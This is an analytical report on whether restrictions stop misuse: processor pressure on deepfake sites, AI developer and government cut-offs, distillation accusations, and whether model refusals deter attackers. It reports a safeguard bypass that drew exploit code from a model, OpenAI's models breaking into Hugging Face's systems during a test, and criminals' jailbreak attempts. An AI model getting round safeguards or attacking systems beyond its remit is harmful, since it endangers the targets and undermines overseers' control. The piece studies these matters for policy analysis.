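Civitai also cited new American and European laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so it might have adopted some version of the ban without the payment companies' involvement. The payment companies probably determined the timing, since Civitai said in its notice that it had to finish the removal that week to prepare for their service.

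Payment companies have so much leverage partly because a site that switches processors may still face the same condition, because most processors depend on the same card networks, chiefly Visa and Mastercard. A processor also earns little from any one small site, which makes its threat to withdraw service believable.

Tensor.Art, a Civitai competitor, also temporarily restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities because of pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. That left the makers of such models with fewer easy places to publish them.

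Sites can replace some of the lost income. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) review earlier research and conclude that cutting off payments does little to deter harmful content. They note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew. Civitai is still a partial exception, because it accepted a broad ban in the hope of getting ordinary payments back.

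The payment companies changed Civitai's conduct more than they reduced the supply of models. Users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Other copies may remain on users' computers or circulate privately, as *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out.

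We can't calculate a leakage rate from the 5,000 copies without knowing how many models Civitai removed and how often people use the copies compared with the originals. Someone who once generated pictures on Civitai's own site may now have to find the file and run it on other hardware, and some people probably give up.

### Where did MrDeepFakes' users go?

MrDeepFakes opened in 2018, about a week after Reddit banned a deepfake community, and closed on 5 May 2025. A notice on the site said that a critical service provider had left permanently and that lost data made it impossible to continue, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The data loss may explain why the site stayed closed while Kiwi Farms recovered, since the owner of an independent site can normally restore it from a backup. The operators may also have feared prosecution. A week before the site closed,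 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for the effects on the message board 4chan and two unnamed pornographic sites. For each section on deepfakes or AI images, they built a comparison from other sexual sections of the same site, weighted so that their combined activity closely matched that section's activity before the House vote. They attributed any later gap between the two to the law and the closure together.

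| Site and section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, AI-generated images | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, sexual requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

Two other sections of Site B, for fakes and for celebrities, showed no significant change. The 4chan result is less certain than the other two because the board was offline for 11 days in April and the statistical test had only nine other sections for comparison. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for deepfakes.

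The study is good evidence that the law and the closure did not suppress deepfakes on these sites. It is weaker evidence that MrDeepFakes' users moved to them, because it does not track individual users. Activity on Site A began to pull ahead in mid-March, weeks before the House vote and around the time the UK began enforcing its Online Safety Act. Better AI tools could also have increased activity in the deepfake sections without affecting the comparison sections.

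The size of the increase also suggests that migration was not the only cause. MrDeepFakes had accumulated about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Site A alone gained more than five times that number. Even if MrDeepFakes was much busier than average in its last months, its former users could hardly account for the whole rise. Some probably moved, but most of the growth may have come from people who had never posted on MrDeepFakes.

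## What happens when a developer or its government cuts off users?

A developer can withdraw a model as quickly as a cloud company can close an account, but the developer's customers usually have more alternatives than the cloud company's. They can buy a rival's model, download an open-weight one or, if they have lost only the newest model, return to an older one from the same developer. A cut-off hurts most when the withdrawn model is far better than the best alternative and customers have had no time to prepare.

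### Anthropic and Windsurf

In early June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, which sells an AI coding tool, less than a week's notice that it was ending almost all direct supply of its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. As Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) explains, Windsurf could buy some capacity from other companies that ran the models, but not enough at such short notice. Windsurf cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to attract users to it. Free users lost direct access to the Claude models, but anyone with an Anthropic account could connect it to Windsurf and pay Anthropic directly.

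Anthropic was therefore still willing to serve Windsurf's users, and those who already had accounts lost little more than convenience. The cutoff mainly hurt Windsurf, which could no longer offer some of its recommended models in its own product.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan thought it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and said Anthropic was also short of computing power. Neither company mentioned a condition that Windsurf could have met to keep its access. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping a competitor, and stopping sales achieved that immediately. The cutoff cost Anthropic little because, with computing power short, other customers could use the same capacity.

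OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf, and Cognition, another coding company, bought Windsurf in July. By 16 July, paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. The interruption had lasted about six weeks and ended soon after Anthropic's main reason for it no longer applied.

### Bans on countries and their companies

In late June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would block their access to its API, which lets other programs use its models. The block covered every country and territory that OpenAI didn't serve, including mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in China, but it had enforced its limits on developers only lightly, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*.

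Chinese rivals immediately offered OpenAI's customers free help with switching. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* lists eight such companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Moonshot. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, offered 150 million free tokens and Alibaba 22 million. Baidu offered 50 million, plus more to match any credit a customer still had with OpenAI. The expense of switching models had been the main obstacle for developers, so these offers improved their outside option just as OpenAI was withdrawing. A ban can have this effect whenever rivals are willing to pay for customers to switch.

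Business customers that Microsoft accepted could keep using OpenAI's models by buying them from Microsoft, which had the right to sell them through its own cloud, including in China. On 25 June, the day many Chinese developers learned of the block, Microsoft published a guide to moving from OpenAI's service to its own. Lu attributes this to Microsoft having large sales targets in China, while OpenAI had none.

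It is less clear how many developers moved to Chinese models. Industry insiders quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, expected most companies to suffer little, since they could use domestic models or buy OpenAI's through Microsoft. Lu found developers on social media more doubtful. They had put up with extra costs and unreliable connections to reach OpenAI's models, which suggests they thought the Chinese ones were considerably worse.

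Lu also recalls that the search engine Baidu gained from Google's departure from China in 2010. Baidu's market share rose from below 60% in early 2009 to above 70% by mid-2010. But that period starts about a year before Google left, so Baidu may have made some of the gain anyway.

Anthropic went further in September 2025 by barring any organisation that companies from an unsupported region control, wherever it operates. That includes any organisation in which such companies own more than 50%, directly or indirectly. Anthropic's services were already unavailable in China, but the company acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese companies had kept using them, for instance through subsidiaries in other countries.

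Anthropic said it banned Chinese-controlled companies because Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and because Chinese companies could use Claude to build military applications or improve their own competing models. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions.

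Giving up that much revenue made Anthropic's stated concern more believable, but it didn't stop the restricted companies from using Claude. A year later, American agencies accused Alibaba of having extracted training data from Claude in late 2025, within months of the new rule.

### Resold access and distillation

Alibaba is accused of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's answers serve as worked examples, so a developer can reproduce some of that model's abilities without repeating the research behind them.

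On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
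| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, used for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of models' written reasoning and of data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

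The agencies say some of this access came through a grey market of resellers. Resold access weakens a ban as smuggled chips do, but it doesn't require shipping any goods. The developer may not know who its users are, so it can't easily tell whether its ban is working.

The advisory also disputes DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, which it says leaves out the cost of distilled data. It says only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Among other measures, it recommends that developers subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. That would make the stolen data less useful, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

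China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

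The ministry is right that the technique is common. But the American complaint is mainly about access, because the agencies say the companies used models without permission and broke the developers' terms. The licence of a Chinese open-weight model may allow an American company to train on it.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The security expert Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted by Just Security, similarly calls it part of the reason.

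The volume of data doesn't settle the question. Ten billion tokens would be only about 0.03% of the 35 trillion that Meituan used to train LongCat 2.0. But developers can use distilled answers late in training, when a small number of good examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning. Comparing the same model trained with and without the distilled data would give much better evidence, but only the developers can do that.

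American officials have also argued that distillation can't bring lasting success. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" this way, according to Associated Press (2026). In a White House memo, the science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distilled abilities may not last as American developers get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

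Kratsios's prediction implies that the gap should widen, but so far it hasn't. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about half as far behind the closed frontier at its release as DeepSeek-R1 had been. Bessent may be right that a company can't overtake a model by copying it, but a customer who has lost access to an American model only needs a replacement that is good enough.

### The order of June 2026

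On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required a licence for any foreign person, anywhere in the world, to use either model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that day. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

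The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic complied but objected that the order denied attackers almost nothing. It tested other models on the same material and found that GPT-5.5, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. All the models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could check it.

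The argument for the order is that the bypass might have exposed other, more dangerous abilities. Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks, while Opus 4.8 scored 40%, according to Dataconomy. A bypass that exposed all of Mythos 5's ability to write attacks would have given attackers much more than they could get from Opus. After three days, the government couldn't be sure how much this bypass exposed, and a pause gave it time to find out. That supports a short suspension, but it doesn't explain why the order depended on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

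On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order's licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before and sends them to Opus 4.8.

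Anthropic had no outside option because it couldn't legally serve foreign users without a licence, and only the government could issue one. The letter set no condition for lifting the order, but the government lifted it after Anthropic had built the filter and promised earlier access for official testers, faster reports of security problems and computing power for joint research. This looks like coercion, although Anthropic would probably have done some of these things anyway. It had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it routinely repairs its safeguards when someone finds a way around them. The order most clearly affected how quickly Anthropic made the repair.

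The US restrictions on Anthropic may also have influenced other developers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and that OpenAI complied. A request is more persuasive when a competitor has just lost its best product to a government order, but OpenAI might have agreed anyway.

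### What did Fable's users do?

The order affected one developer, so users could switch to models from any other. In the following week Kilo, a company whose coding tool offers hundreds of models, published a post titled *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*. It recommended GPT-5.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and two Chinese models, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 Code, as replacements. MiniMax M3 cost about a fortieth as much as Fable and soon became the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter.

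The day after the order, Z.ai began to roll out GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that many developers considered close to the best American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Z.ai must have built the model well before the order, but it used the order to advertise the model. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the company as saying that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

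Weekly figures from OpenRouter, collected in *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), show how use changed. The table gives five of the eight developers it covers.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
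| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The same figures provide little evidence that the order caused the loss. Anthropic's share fell by 15% between the second week and the fourth, but Google's fell by 16% and MiniMax's by 28%, and neither was subject to an order. A cheap new model would probably have taken customers from all three.

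Anthropic's traffic also grew. The company handled about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable's release, 5.95 trillion in the week of the release and 5.63 trillion in the last full week without Fable. Many users probably went back to Opus 4.8, which was already in their software. The figures can't show how much more traffic Anthropic would have had if Fable had stayed available.

Users with difficult work lost some capability when they returned to Opus. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, Fable scored 80.3% and Opus 69.2%. On the harder FrontierCode Diamond, the scores were 29.3% and 13.4%. But Kilo had compared GPT-5.5 with Fable and found them similar at coding overall, so even these users may have had a good substitute from OpenAI.

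Large companies had little time to switch models. Chen and Soni report that moving a company's AI systems typically takes several months, much longer than the order lasted. One analyst they quote expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some of their work to GLM-5.2 and leave the rest where it was. Some American and European companies, especially in banking and other regulated industries, refuse to use Chinese models however little they cost.

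The financial damage seems to have been brief. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. By August, businesses were spending more on Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than on Fable.

These effects are probably smaller than those of cutting off an established model. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few companies had built anything important on it. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that systems at some of those companies stopped in the middle of a task. If the government had withdrawn Opus 4.8 as well, Anthropic's customers would have lost their easiest substitute along with the product they relied on.

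Foreign governments had more reason to worry than ordinary customers did. Institutions in about 15 countries had received access to Anthropic's restricted models for security work. After the order, Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI. Switching would protect Japan from a dispute between Washington and Anthropic, but not from an order covering every American developer. The request to limit GPT-5.6 made that risk concrete, and several governments became more interested in building their own models.

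### Mythos Preview and the value of a delay

In April 2026, two months before the Fable release, Anthropic voluntarily restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic reported that the model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

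This kind of restriction can work even if it is temporary, because a defender only needs to find a flaw, repair it and get the repair installed before attackers have a model that can find it too. If attackers are 60 days behind, a browser repair that takes 40 days to write and distribute will arrive in time, but a repair for hospital equipment that is updated once a year probably won't. Each extra week of delay protects more systems, even if a rival is certain to catch up.

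The length of the delay depends on what counts as comparable capability, and who has it:

- **The public.** Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first model of this class that anyone could use, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports. That was two months after the limited release, but Fable's safeguards blocked most of the hacking ability.
- **Rival developers.** In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had found an unknown flaw during a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Meta reported a similar incident in August. At least two competitors therefore had models capable of real attacks within about four months, though nobody has shown that these models were as good as Mythos Preview.
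- **Users of open-weight models.** In late July a British and American test found Kimi K3 still well behind the best closed models at writing attacks. Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October, so open models had by then reached about the level of closed models in March or April.

The third group matters most because no developer can monitor or block an attacker who runs a downloaded model. Based on Epoch AI's figures, defenders probably had a head start of six months or more over such attackers.

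Anthropic used part of the restriction period to prepare safeguards for a public release. In the month before Fable's launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. Government agencies, private companies and its own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break them. This work remained useful after the restriction ended because it let the public use a model of the same class with most of its hacking ability blocked.

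Whether the defenders used their time as well depends on how many flaws they fixed, since finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that AI may now be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. If so, a longer head start would have revealed more flaws without making systems much safer. Extra engineers to write and install repairs would have helped more.

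The choice of Glasswing partners matters too. Anyone who uses a major browser benefits when its maker repairs it. But a small hospital or water company that runs its own unusual software couldn't use the model to check that software, and such organisations often have the weakest defences.

*Sovereign by necessity?* also suggests that developers' warnings about dangerous models may partly be marketing. A restricted release attracts attention, and it lets a company short of computing power choose its customers. But Mythos 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench shows that Anthropic had an unusual capability to withhold.

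The June order then hindered the defenders. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 three days after receiving it. The first American organisations regained access after two weeks and foreign partners waited longer, while rival developers and attackers carried on as before.

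## Do model refusals stop people from getting what they ask for?

A refusal restricts a single request. The user keeps their account and can take the request to any other model. Most refusals set no condition the user could meet, so they deny help rather than coerce the user. How much help they deny depends on how well the best model that would answer can do the job.

### When several models refuse

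Suppose ten equally capable models each refuse a certain kind of harmful request 90% of the time. If the refusals are independent, the chance that five models all refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance that all ten refuse is 35%. A user who tries all ten therefore gets an answer about two times in three. If each model refused 99% of the time, the chance that all ten refuse would be 90%.

Real refusals are unlikely to be independent, because developers worry about similar harms and train their models in similar ways. If 80% of the requests are so plainly harmful that every model refuses them, and each model independently refuses the other 20% half the time, each model still refuses 90% overall. But a user who tries all ten now fails about 80% of the time, because trying more models helps only with the borderline requests.

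The average refusal rate can also be high when one model is very permissive. If nine models refuse everything and the tenth refuses nothing, the average is again 90%, but anyone who knows about the tenth model gets an answer at once. The table shows how often a user who picks models at random fails to get an answer in each case.

| Models tried | Independent refusals | Mostly shared refusals | One model never refuses |
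|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 81% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 80% | 0% |

In the last case, the nine strict developers can't reduce what a well-informed user gets, however careful they are, but the tenth could reduce it to nothing by adopting their policy.

Safety tests usually score one model at a time. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company choosing a model needs these scores, but they don't show whether different models refuse the same requests. To measure how often refusals stop people from getting what they ask for, a tester would have to give every model the same requests and count those that no capable model answers.

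### What the permissive model can do

People who get an answer despite refusals may still get a worse one. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI models measured this difference in quality for hacking by testing Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack.

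In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

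Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so, as *Sovereign by necessity?* points out, they were not comparing Kimi K3 with the models the public can use. That is a drawback for comparing products, but it is the right comparison for judging refusals, because a user who is refused loses what the closed model could have done and is left with what the permissive model can do.

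By that measure, refusals by the best closed models withheld a great deal in July. A user who wanted a complete attack on one of the V8 flaws could not have got it from Kimi K3. But only a few of the newest models had this advantage. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had scored 40% on ExploitBench in separate testing, so its refusals withheld much less.

An attacker who is willing to break into any company also loses less than the averages suggest. A success rate of one in ten is poor against a single chosen target, but it would mean about ten break-ins across 100 equally weak networks. That rate comes from only ten attempts, so the true figure could easily be 1% or 40%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because it had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attack.

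People who are refused help with simpler work may be able to get the same help from a free model. Lawfare argues that free models have caught up with closed ones enough to be "extremely useful" in attacks. Its evidence is an evaluation of an earlier Kimi model, which was competitive with the closed models of its time on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The argument is therefore strong for routine hacking but weaker for the rare skills that led Anthropic to restrict its Mythos models.

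### Leaving the ability out

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that it could fulfil. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the ability remains in the weights, and people who hold the weights can often reverse the training easily. The institute found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning a dangerous skill at all. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of how well the model exploits real software flaws.

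| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. One likely reason the cuts didn't lower the score further is that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Deeper cuts might have made the model worse at programming, and Moonshot was advertising it as nearly equal to Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

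Moonshot's cuts reduced the share of tasks attackers can solve by 4.8 percentage points rather than 9.5, because attackers can download DeepSeek's model instead. The better of the two open models would have solved 90.5% of the tasks without the cuts and solves 85.7% with them. This reduction lasts only until someone publishes a stronger model. Moonshot still achieved its stated aim, since its release did not exceed what DeepSeek had already made available. If DeepSeek had made similar cuts, Moonshot's would have reduced what attackers can do by more.

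Removing an ability also affects people with good reasons to use it. A developer that keeps its model closed can switch off some safeguards for a security team it has vetted, but a downloaded model has the same gaps in its knowledge for everyone. Anyone who wants to fill those gaps has to train the model further, which takes more data and skill than reversing a refusal.

### Which models attackers choose

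In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC says attackers combine ready-made hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

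A reseller gets a customer past a ban, but the model still refuses what it would refuse anyone else. Someone who downloads an open model needs no account and may be able to remove the refusals too.

ARTEX, the most widely discussed of the hacking tools, gives some evidence of which models attackers prefer. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing, but criminals and state-sponsored groups adopted it. ARTEX has no built-in model and works with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled installations, and DeepSeek's Flash models were used most. The FBI attributes this to their ability, low cost and lack of observable guardrails.

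Attackers' reasons for choosing a model are hard to separate, because the permissive models are also the cheap ones. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. An attacker who runs hundreds of attempts might choose DeepSeek even if Claude never refused anything. In that case, Claude's refusals would have no effect on the attacker, and the popularity of Chinese models would not be evidence that refusals drove attackers to them.

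Some attackers still use closed models. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes how Cisco's security researchers collected logs from attackers' machines and found the attackers using Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Either the safeguards failed to stop these users, or much of what they asked for was ordinary programming that no model would refuse. The logs came from machines running such applications, so they can't show how popular closed models are compared with open ones.

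The NCSC adds that the attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, that the tools give a typical attacker "no new capability", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Attacks like these don't require a very good model, so refusals by the best models do little to prevent them, though those refusals may prevent rarer and more difficult attacks.

ARTEX's developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and modified versions kept spreading. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet.

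### Casual and determined users

Whether refusals stop people depends on how hard they are willing to look for help elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people want help with something harmful. Of these, 900 are casual users who ask one mainstream model and give up if it refuses, while 100 are determined users who keep looking until they find a permissive model that is good enough. If mainstream models refuse 90% of the time, 90 casual users and all 100 determined users get help. Raising the refusal rate to 99% reduces the number of casual users who get help to nine, but all 100 determined users still get it.

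Refusals stop 81% of these people in the first case and 89% in the second. The benefit is large if each of them would do about the same amount of harm, as may be true of harassment with fake images, but small if the determined users would do nearly all the harm.

The best evidence on this difference comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which examines discussions among cybercriminals and concludes that safeguards make it harder for novices to use AI in crime on a large scale. After late 2024, many forum users were frustrated because ways around mainstream models' safeguards had become hard to find and usually stopped working within about a week.

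Interest in "Dark AI" services, whose sellers advertise models without safeguards, has also declined since early 2024. Members still directed newcomers to these services but said surprisingly little about using them. A model without safeguards is a poor substitute if it isn't capable enough for the task. But many members reported that DeepSeek's models, which are far more capable than a typical Dark AI service, were less strict than American ones.

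Forum posts are an imperfect record of what people do, since someone with a reliable method has reason to keep quiet about it. The study also appeared in March 2026, before ARTEX, a tool that the FBI says lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. Novices no longer have to search for a permissive model if a tool already works with one, so refusals probably hinder them less now than they did in March.

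There is little direct evidence on how many refused users go elsewhere. A developer can see that a user left after a refusal, but not what the user did next. Police and security agencies mostly see attackers who found a model that worked, not people who gave up, so their reports make refusals look less effective than they are. Developers' own figures overstate the effect of refusals, because developers count every refused request as a success even if another model then answered it.

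The closest comparable case with user counts is the campaign against Kiwi Farms, in which the site lost a much larger share of its casual users than of its core users. Switching models is usually easier than reaching a disrupted website, though. A service such as OpenRouter could produce better evidence by counting how often users send a refused request to another model and how often that model answers it.

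### Does refusing push misuse out of sight?

Some critics argue that restrictions move demand to places where nobody can monitor it. Gomes (2026) applies this argument to limits on access to AI, particularly open-weight models, in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes expects people who have no supervised alternative to turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules, so that authorities can see less of what people do but the risk doesn't fall in proportion.

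Gomes's evidence is mostly about restrictions other than model refusals. Gomes cites chip smuggling, which shows that determined buyers will break the law for valuable hardware, and a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Those employees were ignoring an employer's rule, and the tools may not have refused any of their requests. The survey also doesn't show how many employees would have used the tools without a ban, so it doesn't measure how much use the bans prevented.

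For a refusal to backfire, moving misuse out of sight has to do more harm than the refusal prevents. Suppose a developer could answer every harmful request and rely on monitoring to stop a share d of the misuse in time. The remaining 1 − d would succeed. If the developer refuses instead, a share m of the users move to another model, where they succeed q times as often as they would have with the original. Refusing is worse only if

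m × q > 1 − d

Without refusals, 700 of 1,000 misuse attempts would succeed if monitoring stopped 30% of them. If the model refuses and half the users move to an equally good model, 500 would succeed, so refusing is better. Refusing is worse only when more than 70% of the users move.

The case for refusing is stronger when the substitute is weaker. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 succeeded about a seventh as often as the strongest closed model. If q is one-seventh, refusing would be better even if every user switched to the open model, unless monitoring could stop more than 86% of the misuse. But q rises towards 1 as open models catch up, and it may already be close to 1 for routine attacks. So the argument that refusals backfire gets stronger over time, provided that the closed developer's monitoring works well.

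There is some evidence that developers can detect misuse of models they host. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations. Had the group run a downloaded model on its own machines, no developer could have noticed. However, the detection came too late to stop the group from breaking into a small number of its targets.

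A developer can also keep monitoring a user after refusing a request. The refused request stays in the developer's records, and a series of them can justify closing an account or warning the authorities. The developer stops seeing a user's requests only when that user leaves. Banning a whole country gives up more information, because people who never get an account leave no requests to examine. The claim that restriction hides misuse therefore applies better to bans on groups of customers than to refusals.

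Refusals can also lead harmless users to switch to open models. Security teams need some of the same help as attackers, and a team that is refused too often has good reason to switch. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face relied partly on open-weight models to fight off the attack by OpenAI's models in July. Gomes suggests subsidising access to monitored cloud services as one way to keep more users under supervision. Such a service could keep legitimate security teams on closed models, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing did for its partners, but Gomes accepts that people who want to avoid supervision would still go elsewhere.

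## Does one company's refusal matter if a rival will take the work?

A company that turns down a contract achieves little if a rival accepts it, just as one AI model's refusal achieves little if another model answers the same request. People often defend accepting such work by saying "if I don't, someone else will". According to this replacement argument, the company loses a sale by refusing and changes nothing else.

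The argument that refusing makes no difference because a rival will take the work is fully right only if the rival is as good, as cheap and as quick, and would behave the same way whether or not the first company refused. Suppose Alder, an AI developer, turns down a five-year contract to analyse intercepted messages. There is a 90% chance that a rival takes the contract, but the rival's model does the job only 80% as well and starts a year late, so it covers four of the five years. On average the agency gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 58%, of what Alder would have supplied, and refusing prevents the other 42%. This is leakage again, but for one contract instead of a whole market.

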